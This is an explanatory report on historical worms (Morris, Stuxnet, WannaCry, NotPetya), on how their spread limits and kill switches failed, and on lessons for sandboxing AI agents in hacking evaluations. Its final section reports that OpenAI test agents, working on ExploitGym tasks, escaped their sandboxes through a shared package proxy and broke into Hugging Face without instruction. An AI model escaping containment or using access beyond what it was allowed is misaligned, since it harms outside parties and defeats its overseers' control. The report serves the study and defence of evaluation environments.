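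On appeal, Morris argued that the government should have had to prove that he meant not only to get into the computers but also to stop people from using them. The word "intentionally" appears once in the section, before the part about access, and he read it as applying to the damage as well. This reading had some support in a Senate report, which described the section as aimed at people who intentionally damage data, and a House report, which called the offence "malicious damage".

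The government relied partly on a comma that separates the access from the damage in the law's wording. The judges did not find the comma decisive and gave more weight to how the wording had changed. In the 1984 version, Congress had put "knowingly" before the access and again before the damage. In 1986 it changed the word to "intentionally" and used it only once, before the access. Congress had explained that it wanted the stricter word to protect people who access someone else's computer by accident, a concern about access rather than damage. The judges therefore ruled that the government had to prove only that Morris had intended the access.

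Morris also argued that he had merely gone beyond the access he was allowed, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The judges rejected this too, because he had used flaws in the mail program and the user information program to enter computers where he had no account, rather than using the programs to send mail or look anyone up.

Under this ruling, someone who deliberately breaks into computers is responsible even for damage he tried to prevent, so a faulty limit on copies is no defence. Kerr, a scholar of computer crime law, notes that another federal appeals court read a later version of the law the same way in *United States v. Sablan* (1996). But the Morris ruling depends on Morris having meant to get in. The Senate report says Congress did not want to punish "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. An evaluator whose agent enters a stranger's computer because of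 a wrong network setting seems closer to that description than to Morris, at least under the 1986 wording.

### The origin of CERT

On 8 November the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, held a meeting to review the outbreak. The participants concluded that the worm had been stopped so quickly almost entirely because Unix experts knew one another. Other people had not known whom to tell. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting advice about repairs and had no Unix expert to choose between them. When the MIT team phoned Berkeley before dawn on Friday to exchange code, even they struggled to convince the person who answered that they weren't the attacker.

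The meeting recommended a permanent centre for reporting such emergencies, but nobody set one up immediately. On 29 November, an intruder from Arpanet, the research network, broke into a computer on Milnet, a military network. Operators cut the links between the two networks. Two days of rumours followed, partly because the agency in charge described the disconnection as a test.

According to Spafford, this second alarm so soon after the worm prompted the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) to create the Computer Emergency Response Team, later the CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University. The team was to act as a central switchboard during security emergencies and call on volunteer experts from government agencies and laboratories. At first it served only Arpanet and Milnet, and Spafford worried that separate teams for other networks might become rivals and make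 coordination harder. GAO welcomed the new response teams but did not think they were enough. It called for a group of federal agencies to set security policy for the whole internet, which then had no one in charge.

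## Stuxnet beyond Natanz

Stuxnet was a worm built to damage uranium centrifuges at one plant, near Natanz in Iran. Morris gave his worm a single limit, on copies per machine, and that limit failed. Stuxnet's makers had far more skill and money, and they built in several limits. As far as anyone knows, the worm wrecked no machinery outside Iran's nuclear programme. But it reached about 100,000 computers, and its spread exposed the operation.

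The United States and Israel wrote the worm, according to *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012), a New York Times article based on interviews with unnamed participants. Neither government had officially acknowledged doing so when the news agency AFP reported on the worm later that year. Peterson (2012), in *NY Times Stuxnet Article*, found Sanger's account plausible but noted that it cited no named source or document. One version of how the worm got loose has the same weakness, because it comes from the same unnamed people.

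A centrifuge separates the isotopes in uranium gas by spinning it very fast. Natanz ran its centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades. Industrial controllers (small computers that run machinery) set their speed, and Stuxnet's payload changed it. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, describes how the payload raised the speed from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for a quarter of an hour, and about a month later slowed the centrifuges almost to a stop before speeding them up again. He thinks the makers wanted the rotors to break early and Iran's engineers to blame themselves, a plan that could work only while it stayed secret.

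### Across the air gap

The controllers at Natanz had no connection to the internet. But engineers program such controllers by plugging in an ordinary Windows computer, often a laptop, and they carry files to that computer on removable drives. The air gap blocked network traffic but not the files that engineers carried in on these drives and laptops.

Zetter, in *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, an excerpt from her 2014 book, explains that the makers therefore started by infecting outside companies that probably worked for the plant, so that employees would unknowingly carry the worm in. Langner adds that these contractors had much weaker security than the plant, and that no guard stopped them from connecting their equipment to the plant's most critical systems.

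Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* reconstructs the rest of the worm's route. The worm copied itself to removable drives and to other computers on the same local network. On a computer with Siemens's programming software, it could add its payload to the controllers that the computer programmed. Its makers could not count on reaching such a computer from outside, so the worm carried everything it needed for the sabotage. Copies on the same local network compared version numbers, and the newer one updated the older, so an update could reach a machine that had never been online.

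An earlier version was in circulation by November 2007. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that it spread only through project files for the Siemens software, so it could not infect a computer without that software. From 2009 the worm could infect Windows computers that had nothing to do with industrial control, and this led to most of the unintended infections. Langner suspects that by then the makers had lost their direct access to the right people's computers, or that contractors they couldn't reach had set up the part of the plant they now wanted to attack.

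An engineer at Neda, one of the Iranian companies that carried Stuxnet, came close to discovering it. On 22 July 2009, about two weeks after the worm entered the company, he wrote on a Siemens user forum that every PC there was showing the same error. He suspected a virus on flash drives, because files he moved by CD or DVD caused no trouble. His colleagues scanned their machines and found nothing. According to Zetter, the discussion ended with no sign of a solution, 11 months before anyone identified the worm.

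### The limits its makers built in

The strictest limit applied to the payload. Before changing a motor's speed, the worm checked for a particular model of Siemens controller and at least 33 frequency converters (devices that control motor speed) from two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. The payload then normally monitored the motors for nearly two weeks, checking that they ran within a certain range of high speeds. A controller at a waterworks or a car factory would be very unlikely to meet these conditions.

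This check protected machinery, but not the computers the worm passed through. Stuxnet hid its files on those computers and contacted its makers' servers, which could send back any program for it to run. Symantec found no sign that the makers had sent additional programs this way, but the computers' owners still depended on the makers' restraint.

Another limit applied to removable drives. Once a drive had infected three computers, the worm deleted itself from the drive. By default, a copy also stopped infecting new drives when it was 21 days old. These rules restricted what one drive or one copy could do, but nothing restricted the number of drives. Suppose that each infected computer passes the worm to one new drive, and that each drive infects its full three computers. The number of new infections triples at every step, and the tenth step alone adds:

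3¹⁰ = 59,049 computers

Real spread would be slower, because colleagues share drives and often plug them into computers that already have the worm. But on the same assumptions, the cap would end the spread only if fewer than one infected computer in three passed the worm to a new drive. Infections over a local network didn't count towards the cap.

Like Welchia, Stuxnet had an expiry date. After 24 June 2012 it would no longer install itself on a computer or copy itself to a drive. That date fell two years after the worm's discovery and did not limit how far it could spread before then. The expiry also did not repair controllers that already held the payload.

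Stuxnet's makers also restricted how it searched for victims. Langner stresses that it never tried random internet addresses. It moved only between computers that shared a local network or exchanged drives. This boundary was loose because local networks lacked clear edges. Contractors plugged the same laptop into one client's network after another, and companies linked distant offices through virtual private networks, which carry local traffic over the internet. The worm could therefore cross a continent without breaking the restriction.

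Every limit on Stuxnet's spread applied to only one drive, one copy or one network, except for a stop date that came too late to matter. The limit on damage relied on a very detailed description of the target. Few evaluators give an AI agent a description that detailed.

### How far it spread

Symantec began monitoring traffic to Stuxnet's command-and-control servers on 20 July 2010. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60,000 in Iran and 40,000 elsewhere, and had seen connections from more than 155 countries.

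The true total was probably higher, because Symantec could count only computers that contacted the servers. This excluded infected machines behind an air gap, which were the ones the makers cared about most. Reports of new infections from Iran also stopped on 22 August, most likely because Iran had blocked connections to the servers. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) gives a figure of hundreds of thousands of infections but does not explain it. Symantec's count is safer to use, as a minimum.

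### How it got out

The best-known account of the escape comes from Sanger's sources. D'Ascanio (2015) reprinted much of Sanger's article in a legal casebook, including the passage in which officials brief President Obama in the summer of 2010. They told him that the worm should never have left Natanz, but that an error in the code had let it spread to an engineer's computer while it was connected to the centrifuges. When the engineer later connected to the internet elsewhere, the worm did not detect that its environment had changed. One of the briefers suspected that the Israelis had modified the code.

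Part of this story is technically impossible. Langner points out that an infected controller held only Stuxnet's payload, not the code that spread it, so a laptop could not have caught the worm from a controller. In *Another Stuxnet Post*, Schneier (2012) relays the same objection from Larry Constantine, who had helped design some of Siemens's programming tools. Constantine added that Stuxnet couldn't travel over the internet in the way the story required.

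One of those readers replied that the laptop might have picked up the worm from another computer on the plant's network. Constantine answered that engineers at a secure site disconnect a laptop from everything else before plugging it into a controller. But the laptop could have been on the plant's network earlier, or a colleague could have plugged an infected drive into it. His answer rebuts Sanger's version of the story but not a simpler one, in which somebody carried an infected laptop out of Natanz.

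Better evidence comes from the worm itself. Each time Stuxnet infected a computer, it added the computer's name, its network and the time to a record it carried, so anyone with a copy could trace its path. Symantec collected 3,280 different samples and traced about 12,000 infections back to ten starting points in five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. According to TechCentral.ie's *Five Iranian industrial automation companies were first Stuxnet victims* (2014), Symantec's Liam O Murchu concluded that the worm had spread into Natanz rather than escaped from it.

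Kaspersky worked out who the five probably were and followed the most important trail. On 23 March 2010 the worm infected a computer at Behpajooh, an engineering company in Isfahan. On 24 April it moved from there to a network that almost certainly belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steel maker, which had links to dozens of other businesses. Within two or three months it had infected thousands of systems, and by July this branch had reached Russia and Belarus.

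These records cover 12,000 traced infections, about an eighth of Symantec's total, and the samples came from wherever people happened to find them. The times depend on each computer's clock, which may have been wrong. A starting point outside Natanz also doesn't show that the worm never left the plant, since a copy that entered and left would still list a contractor first. O Murchu's conclusion is therefore slightly stronger than his starting points can support. Langner, who rejects Sanger's story, assumes that contractors carried infected laptops from Natanz to their other clients.

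The trail through the steel company is harder to dismiss, because it accounts for the widest spread and went directly from one outside company to another. The worm very probably travelled both into and out of Natanz, but it would have spread around the world even if no copy had left the plant.

That leaves the programming error, by which Sanger's sources may have meant a real change. The March 2010 version had a new way of spreading by removable drive and caused 69% of the infections that Symantec traced. But the April version was almost identical, and it hardly spread after the makers infected Behpajooh with it in May. Either the samples are misleading or the worm's spread depended heavily on which computer it infected and whom that computer's owner dealt with. In his first response to Sanger's article, Langner suspected that a source was blaming someone else for an unforeseen effect of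 the design. By 2013 he thought the makers had foreseen the spread and accepted it, because they had programmed the worm to report every computer it infected.

The sources' dates also raise doubts. They told Sanger that a new version of the worm disabled just under 1,000 centrifuges within about a week of the briefing. But the Institute for Science and International Security, in an analysis that D'Ascanio also reprints, dates the removal of about 1,000 centrifuges to late 2009 or early 2010. There may have been two losses, but a simpler explanation is that someone misremembered. The records are a more trustworthy account of how the worm escaped than the briefing is.

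### Damage contained, spread uncontained

Outside Iran, the check on the payload seems to have worked. A Siemens spokesman said the company knew of 15 infected industrial plants, about a third of them in Germany, and that the virus had damaged none of them (SC Magazine, *Stuxnet should serve as wake up call say experts*). A later Siemens presentation (2021) reports 24 infected PCs with its automation software and still no damaged plants. Siemens had an interest in reporting no damage and knew only what its customers told it, but its figures agree with what Symantec found in the code. The oil company Chevron also found the worm on its systems, apparently without damage (Rozenshtein, 2012, *Stuxnet Infected Chevron*).

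Even at Natanz the extent of the damage is uncertain, partly because Iran's centrifuges often broke without sabotage. Zetter reports that the number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell by 984 between June and November 2009. That is exactly six cascades, which suggests that the operators shut down whole groups, so the figure may not be a count of broken machines.

According to Sanger's sources, Stuxnet's makers tested the payload in American government laboratories on centrifuges of the same type, which Libya had surrendered. They could run this test because they could obtain the centrifuges. But the worm's spread depended on the business relationships of an Iranian steel company, and they had no comparable model of those.

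### Discovery and recall

In June 2010 VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, found Stuxnet while investigating computers in Iran that kept crashing and restarting. The worm's wide spread may have contributed to its discovery, because a worm on thousands of computers has many more chances to crash one whose owner calls in an expert. Constantine argues that the spread had nothing to do with the discovery, because the computers were in Iran, but their location doesn't rule this out.

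In 2007, somebody submitted a sample of the restrained early version to VirusTotal, a shared service for checking suspicious files, and no antivirus company understood what it was. Langner says it looked much like a normal Siemens project file. The later version had several zero-days and stolen digital certificates. The certificates let it pass as legitimate software, but any researcher who looked closely could tell from these features that it was something big. It also still contained the old attack, switched off, which led analysts to the version they had missed, so the makers' effort to make the worm spread better exposed both operations.

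By then Stuxnet's makers could not recall it. They had more control over their worm than Morris had over his, since their servers could send updates and the worm included a routine for removing itself from a Windows computer. But Langner found nothing that could disable the payload on a controller. Only engineers at the plant could have done that, by reprogramming each controller from a clean computer. In August 2010 Iran's telecommunications provider blocked connections to the servers, cutting the makers off from the copies in Iran. The remaining copies continued to operate on their own, as designed.

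### Cleaning up and copying

Siemens learned of the worm on 14 July 2010 and offered customers a removal tool eight days later, as Control Global's *Siemens Updates News on Stuxnet Virus* (2010) reports. On 2 August, Microsoft fixed the flaw that let the worm spread by removable drive, but it did not fix another flaw, in the Windows printing software, until mid-September.

Removing the worm from an office computer was fairly simple. Cleaning an industrial site was harder, because Stuxnet hid its changes to controllers from the software that engineers would use to look for them. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned that the removal tool could leave altered files and settings behind, and that an infection might extend to the controllers. Even a plant whose controllers had not been altered would have had to check them. The total cost is unknown, but almost all the victims who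 paid it had no connection to Iran's nuclear programme. Chevron's Mark Koelmel expected the downside to be "far worse than what they actually accomplished", according to Seed Daily's *Chevron says hit by Stuxnet virus in 2010* (2012).

The worm's spread also let anyone study its methods. Langner thinks people who took comfort in how closely the payload fitted Natanz confused the payload with the method. The payload would be useless against a power station, but the makers had shown how to reach a well-guarded plant through its contractors and how to use a controller's normal functions to damage the machinery it runs. A software update can't simply remove those functions, because engineers need them. He also argues that copying the methods would be much cheaper than inventing them, because the largest costs had been intelligence, infiltration and testing.

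Stuxnet's own history supports this forecast. Symantec found that other malicious software had used the removable-drive flaw as early as 2008, and that a security magazine had published the printing flaw in April 2009, more than a year before Microsoft fixed it. Stuxnet also used a flaw that Downadup, a widespread earlier worm, had exploited. If a team with these resources used flaws that others had already found, attackers with less money had even more reason to borrow from Stuxnet.

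## WannaCry and NotPetya

After Stuxnet, Langner feared that attackers would copy its methods. By 2017, they could instead use working attack tools that had been stolen from the US National Security Agency and published. WannaCry and NotPetya soon used the same one. In May, WannaCry locked people's files for ransom and disrupted a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. In June, NotPetya destroyed data at companies around the world. It entered most of them through an accounting program for Ukrainian taxes.

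### EternalBlue

Both programs used EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. It let an attacker run commands on another machine over a network without anyone there clicking on anything. Unnamed officials and employees told the Washington Post that the NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years, according to Goodin's summary in *Fearing Shadow Brokers leak, NSA reported critical flaw to Microsoft*. They said that early versions crashed so many targets that staff called it EternalBlueScreen, and that during that period staff needed a senior supervisor's approval for each target.

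This rule restricted whom the NSA attacked, but not what anyone else could do with a copy of the exploit. One employee recalled the worry that a target might discover the exploit and turn it against the United States, which would have left the whole Department of Defense vulnerable. Officials discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw, but the NSA kept it secret for years.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April the group released a much larger set of tools (Roberts, 2017, *Hackers Warn of ‘Microsoft Apocalypse’ After Latest NSA Leaks*), including EternalBlue. WannaCry appeared four weeks later, 59 days after the patch.

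A former Pentagon official quoted by Goodin credits the NSA with warning Microsoft, but faults the agency because no senior official told the public how serious the flaw was. A more prominent warning might have drawn attackers' attention to the flaw, but they could already find it by studying the patch.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military, according to Fortune (2017). The comparison understates the danger in one respect, because an exploit, unlike a missile, can be used more than once. Other people can also obtain an exploit without stealing it. Symantec found that a group linked to Chinese intelligence was using some of the NSA's tools almost a year before the Shadow Brokers published them, according to The Hacker News. Symantec suggested that the group might have reconstructed the tools from the traffic of an NSA attack.

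The NSA lost control of an exploit before anyone built it into a worm. Evaluators whose agents discover zero-days face a smaller version of this problem. Even if the agent never leaves its sandbox, its working exploits remain in transcripts and saved files, and they stay dangerous until the software's maker issues a patch and users install it.

### WannaCry's kill switch

WannaCry began spreading at about 8 a.m. UTC on Friday 12 May 2017. It encrypted a computer's files and demanded $300 in bitcoin to restore them. Unlike Stuxnet, it tried to spread to random internet addresses as well as to machines on the local network.

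Before spreading or encrypting anything, each new copy of WannaCry tried to contact a website with a long, meaningless name. Nobody had registered the domain, so the attempt failed and the copy carried on. If the attempt succeeded, the copy quit.

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, triggered this kill switch without knowing that it existed. He describes the event in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), published under his pen name, MalwareTech. At about 2:30 p.m., he saw reports of attacks on health services across the country. A friend gave him a copy of the program. He ran it in an isolated environment, saw it try to contact an unregistered domain, and registered the domain at once. He did this routinely, and had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year, because malicious programs often receive commands from a domain, and its owner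 can count the infected machines and warn the victims.

The registration stopped WannaCry before anyone understood why. Hutchins sent his copy to an analyst, who couldn't get it to do anything. At about 6:30 p.m. an employee read the code and told Hutchins that registering the domain had caused the encryption, which led to some panic. Another researcher had just posted the opposite conclusion. Hutchins ran the program again and nothing happened. Then he blocked its path to the domain, and it encrypted his test files.

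There are two main theories about why the check was there. The makers may have wanted to be able to stop the worm by registering the domain themselves. Or they may have wanted to detect analysts' sandboxes, some of which answer requests for any web address, including ones that don't exist. An answer from an unregistered domain would then suggest that somebody was studying the program. Hutchins prefers the second theory and points out that an earlier malicious program, Necurs, made a similar check with five random domain names. Because WannaCry used a single fixed name, registering it made every copy that could reach the domain behave as if it were in a sandbox.

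Mackenzie, in *WannaCry Aftershock*, also thinks sandbox detection is more likely, but adds that only WannaCry's makers could settle the question. The fixed domain name is slight evidence for a deliberate kill switch, because a careful sandbox test would have varied the name. But a deliberate kill switch that any stranger could find in the code and trigger would also have been careless. Sandbox detection is the better guess because there is a precedent for it in Necurs.

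Hutchins's employer, Kryptos Logic, estimated the effect from requests to the domain. Its *WannaCry* (2017) estimates that the worm disrupted a few hundred thousand computers before the registration and reached another two to three million without locking them, and that the switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections in about two weeks. These figures are rough because many computers can share one internet address, a single computer can change addresses, and an infected machine contacted the domain again whenever it restarted. The larger total also counts some machines repeatedly. Kryptos Logic had an obvious interest in a large number, but even its lowest estimate means that the switch spared far more computers than WannaCry had locked.

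The switch worked only while the domain was reachable. Attackers repeatedly flooded Kryptos Logic's servers with traffic, at first from Mirai, a network of hijacked devices. If the servers had gone down, new copies of WannaCry would have failed to reach the domain and started encrypting again. The PARC worm had the opposite, safer default, but Hutchins could not change WannaCry's.

### Where the kill switch failed

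Many companies require their computers to reach websites through a web proxy, much like the egress proxy in ExploitGym. WannaCry's domain check ignored the proxy, even on computers configured to use one. Stevens (2017), in *Quickpost*, tested this on a network with no direct route to the internet. The program could not reach the domain, so it infected the machine. When he altered the program to use the proxy, it reached the domain and did no harm.

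WannaCry's kill switch failed on some of the networks with the tightest control over outgoing traffic. Once a copy got in, for example on an infected laptop, the network's proxy kept it from reaching the signal that would have stopped it. An AI sandbox could have the same fault if the command to end a run has to cross the boundary that contains the agent. Evaluators can avoid this by stopping the model or the virtual machine from outside the sandbox.

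Some defenders disabled the kill switch by blocking its domain, as security teams normally do with any domain that malicious software contacts. Kryptos Logic noted that some firewall operators and internet providers may have blocked it for a time. Fox-IT's *FAQ on the WanaCry ransomware outbreak* (2017) told organisations not to block it. For networks with proxies, CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-012* (2017), from the emergency response team for the European Union's institutions, suggested directing requests for the domain to a web server inside the network. This worked because WannaCry did not check which server answered.

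Hutchins had warned that anyone could remove the check and release the worm again. Over the next few days, several altered versions appeared that kept the check but used different domains. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) describes registering one of these domains, which soon received a request every second. Kryptos Logic thought somebody with basic skills had edited the original file, and found it odd that they had left the check in.

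Others altered WannaCry to ignore its kill switch. Of the 5.1 million attempted infections that the security company Sophos blocked in the last three months of 2018, only 40 involved the original file. Mackenzie identified 12,481 different files and obtained 2,725 of them, which accounted for nearly all the attempts. All 2,725 could ignore the kill switch, and the most common dated from 14 May 2017, two days after the outbreak began. Luckily, the compressed archive that held the encryption program was also damaged in every one, so these versions spread without locking anything.

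These damaged copies gave some protection, because the original worm skipped computers that already had a copy. Mackenzie warns against relying on this, since any computer that WannaCry can infect is also open to much worse attacks.

The domain still mattered, though. Mackenzie quotes an interview in which Jamie Hankins, who had registered it with Hutchins, said that it had prevented about 60 million attempts to encrypt a computer in June 2019 alone. That figure isn't comparable to the 40 original files that Sophos saw in three months. Sophos counted attacks on its customers, and an original copy that could reach the domain quit before attacking anyone. Hankins was presumably counting requests to the domain, and one infected machine could send many. Sophos' *The WannaCry hangover* warns that the original could spread again if the registration lapsed.

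A late outbreak at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, showed how little protection a private network can provide. In August 2018 its staff installed new equipment that already contained malicious software. SecurityWeek reports that TSMC identified the software as a variant of WannaCry and that production stopped for two days. TSMC told shareholders that its firewalls had not kept the software from spreading and that the incident cost US$85 million. The infection made factory equipment malfunction, so the company would lose money whether or not the encryption worked.

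### The effect on the NHS

Nobody aimed WannaCry at the NHS, but according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), it affected at least 80 of England's 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 trusts out of some of their devices. The other 46 reported no infection but were still disrupted. Some had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. Others could not access records they shared with an infected trust, or had disconnected from N3, the broadband network that joined all NHS sites in England.

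WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at 19,494 by adding the usual number of follow-up visits. At least 139 patients with suspected cancer had an urgent referral cancelled, and five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient, but any harm would have been recorded only if trusts noticed and reported it.

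N3 let the worm move between NHS sites. Each trust managed its own computers, so a trust that had not installed patches could expose others over a network they all needed. NHS Digital, which ran the national systems, had asked trusts to install Microsoft's patch on 17 March and again on 28 April. It could not force them to, and the Department of Health had no formal way of checking whether they had. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and all of them had failed.

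The National Audit Office found that most infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which a patch was available. Many people blamed Windows XP, an old system that Microsoft had stopped patching, but it ran on only about 5% of NHS machines. Medical scanners were harder to protect because they often had XP built in and trusts depended on the manufacturers to update them. Trusts could have isolated the scanners from the rest of the network, but staff might then have had to move the results by hand. Better firewall settings at the connection to the internet would have protected even unpatched computers.

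Many trusts repeated a mistake from 1988 by turning off their email to keep the worm out, which left them unable to receive advice from the national bodies. Those bodies had never rehearsed a cyberattack with the trusts. Staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones. Of the 34 trusts locked out of devices, 29 were in two NHS regions. NHS England thinks these regions suffered more because WannaCry reached them earlier in the day, before Hutchins registered the domain.

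WannaCry shared some code with earlier programs by the Lazarus group, which researchers had linked to North Korea. Kryptos Logic considered the overlap suggestive but noted that somebody else could have copied the technique. In December 2017 the US government publicly blamed North Korea, as British ministers had already done.

### How NotPetya got into companies

NotPetya began spreading on 27 June 2017. It looked like an earlier ransomware program called Petya and also demanded payment, but victims could not recover their files by paying. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, concluded with high confidence that the attackers wanted to destroy data rather than make money.

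NotPetya got into companies' networks through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that businesses used to file their Ukrainian taxes. About 80% of Ukrainian businesses had it. According to Sophos, so did most large foreign organisations doing business in Ukraine, and the program regularly went online to download updates. For a multinational company, it was an ordinary program that a local office needed in order to comply with the law.

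The attackers had stolen an administrator's login at the company that makes M.E.Doc. Between April and June they put a backdoor into three of the program's updates. On 27 June they diverted traffic from the update server to their own machine, and the backdoor in customers' copies then downloaded and ran NotPetya.

Talos's dates suggest that only the backdoor had been hidden for five days before the attack, since the last of the altered updates came out on 22 June. Fortune (2017) reported on the day of the attack that the ransomware itself had been hidden for that long.

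The diversion lasted three hours and 19 minutes, and Talos saw no newly infected organisations outside that period. The attackers then restored the server's settings, which closed the route NotPetya used to enter new companies but did not affect the copies already inside.

ePanorama's *A new Petya-like malware hit* (2017) reports that NotPetya could spread within a company through EternalBlue and through two tools that administrators use to run programs on other Windows computers. NotPetya collected login details from the machines it infected and used them with the two tools. If an administrator had logged in to an infected computer, the worm could use that administrator's rights on every other machine that accepted the login.

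Microsoft's patch was not enough to keep NotPetya out. The patch closed the flaw used by EternalBlue, the exploit that The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017) emphasizes, but it did not stop the worm from spreading with valid administrator logins. A company that patched every computer after WannaCry could still lose most of them, because its machines accepted commands sent with an administrator's login even when the worm sent them.

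### Maersk and the ten-billion-dollar estimate

Maersk, the Danish shipping company, was one of the best-known victims. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that a finance executive in Maersk's Ukrainian business had asked for M.E.Doc to be installed on a single computer in Odesa. NotPetya spread from there through the company's worldwide network. Port terminals in several countries could not process containers, and Maersk could not take new bookings through its website.

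To rebuild the network, Maersk needed a copy of the records that determined which users and computers could do what. About 150 servers held these records and continually copied them to one another. The copies protected Maersk if one server failed, but NotPetya wiped every server except one in Ghana, which survived because an unplanned power cut had taken it offline before the worm could reach it. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so staff carried the drive to Britain by plane.

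Maersk's chairman later said staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. He said shipping volume fell only 20% because employees did much of the work by hand. *Maersk NotPetya Cyberattack (2017)* (2026) gives the loss as $300 million, the top of the range Maersk reported.

The usual figure for worldwide damage is $10 billion, from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, who had been President Trump's homeland security adviser, confirmed to Greenberg. Greenberg listed losses for six large companies, including $870 million at the drug maker Merck and $400 million at FedEx's European subsidiary. The six losses add up to about $2.3 billion, which leaves more than three quarters of the total unitemised. There were certainly many other victims, and Talos cites a count by Ukraine's cyber police of more than 2,000 affected companies in that country alone. The $10 billion figure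 may well be about right, but it is an official's estimate and is hard to check because nobody has published the calculations behind it.

### The marker file

NotPetya had no central kill switch, only a local one. When it started on a computer, it checked the main Windows folder for a file with a particular name and quit if the file was there. Its makers probably wanted to avoid running it twice on the same machine. Amit Serper, a researcher at the security company Cybereason, discovered the check on the day of the attack, and administrators began creating the file by hand.

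The file protected only the computer it was on. Hutchins could stop WannaCry on millions of machines by registering one domain, while a company facing NotPetya had to put the file on every computer before the worm got there. Greenberg reports that NotPetya brought down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds. The discovery came too late for most victims, but it helped companies that NotPetya had not yet reached. The file also worked without an internet connection or a server that someone had to keep running.

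### Did the attackers mean to reach beyond Ukraine?

Talos thought the attackers had aimed at both Ukraine and the foreign companies that chose to do business there, and Dark Reading's *Updates to NotPetya Lead to Server Seizure at Ukrainian Software Firm* repeats this. Talos inferred it from the attackers' choice of M.E.Doc, whose users by definition had business in Ukraine. But an attacker who cared only about Ukrainian companies would have had just as much reason to choose M.E.Doc.

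Better evidence comes from the backdoor, which sent the attackers each organisation's official Ukrainian registration number. They had months in which they could have used these numbers to exclude the local branches of foreign companies, though they may not have looked. Dark Reading quotes a researcher at the security company ESET who called the operation thoroughly planned, so it is unlikely that the attackers simply didn't know M.E.Doc had foreign users.

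Other evidence suggests that the attackers were mainly targeting Ukraine. They struck the day before Ukraine's Constitution Day, and Craig Williams of Talos told Fortune that this timing made the attack look more like a political statement than ransomware. *Ukrainian Police Seize Servers From Where NotPetya Outbreak First Spread* lists NotPetya among three ransomware campaigns that used M.E.Doc's servers, all set up to hit only Ukraine. Unlike WannaCry, NotPetya did not try random internet addresses, which would have been an easy way to reach more countries. Western governments hold Russia responsible for NotPetya, so the fact that it hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft, is some evidence against the theory that its makers wanted it to spread abroad.

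In February 2018 the British and American governments publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. Britain said the main targets were Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors, and that the malware's indiscriminate design had made it spread further. The White House called the attack part of Russia's effort to destabilise Ukraine. In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over NotPetya and other attacks. Russia has denied responsibility.

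The attackers probably expected to hit some foreign companies' offices in Ukraine and did not mind. They are less likely to have planned to stop container terminals on other continents or to damage Rosneft. They had a good idea of which organisations they would enter, but knew much less about what each one's computers were connected to. NotPetya also had nothing like Stuxnet's check for one particular plant, so it destroyed data wherever it spread.

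### National borders and network borders

If the attackers hoped to keep most of the damage in Ukraine, the national border did not help them, because companies' networks crossed it. The computers in Maersk's Odesa office accepted the same administrators as those in Copenhagen. NotPetya spread abroad through legitimate connections that companies used every day, so nobody had to break through a barrier at the border.

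The victims made a similar assumption. A security team in Denmark or the United States had little reason to study M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program, and probably thought of any weakness in it as a local problem. But the program's maker could run new code inside each customer's network, and the customer's internal connections determined how far that code could spread. England's NHS trusts were separate organisations with their own managers, but N3 connected their computers in much the same way.

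Talos advised companies to put their Ukrainian offices on a separate network, monitor it closely and allow only the access that business required. This would have limited the damage at Maersk, but an office that shares bookings and accounts with headquarters needs some connection, and each exception weakens the separation. Talos proposed this for Ukraine because the last attack had started there, but the next could start with a payroll program in another country. The more general remedy is to restrict administrators' logins, so that a login stolen from a branch office does not work at headquarters.

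An evaluator should apply the same test to a sandbox. A diagram may show the evaluation environment as separate from the company's other systems, but if a login or access key stored in that environment also works on those systems, an agent that finds it can reach them without exploiting any flaw.

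## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. They were working on ExploitGym tasks, some of which no model had ever solved, and were looking for a way to pass. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but all of them could reach a shared package proxy, and the agents found flaws in it. OpenAI found one of these flaws and rebuilt the proxy, but agents were on the internet again less than two days later.

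### The test and the proxy

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face as saying that OpenAI ran ExploitGym on its own infrastructure and that the benchmark's maintainers had no part in operating it. In the published version, Wang and colleagues gave each agent two hours per task. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it let some agents work for several days. It launched tens of thousands of agents and left out the second stage of scoring, in which another AI agent checks whether the exploit used the assigned flaw.

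About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI never intended to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. OpenAI had switched off the cyber classifiers for both models.

OpenAI assumed that agents could use the package proxy only to install packages. It also assumed that agents in separate sandboxes could not affect one another, but they used the same proxy with the same login, so one agent could leave something there for another to find.

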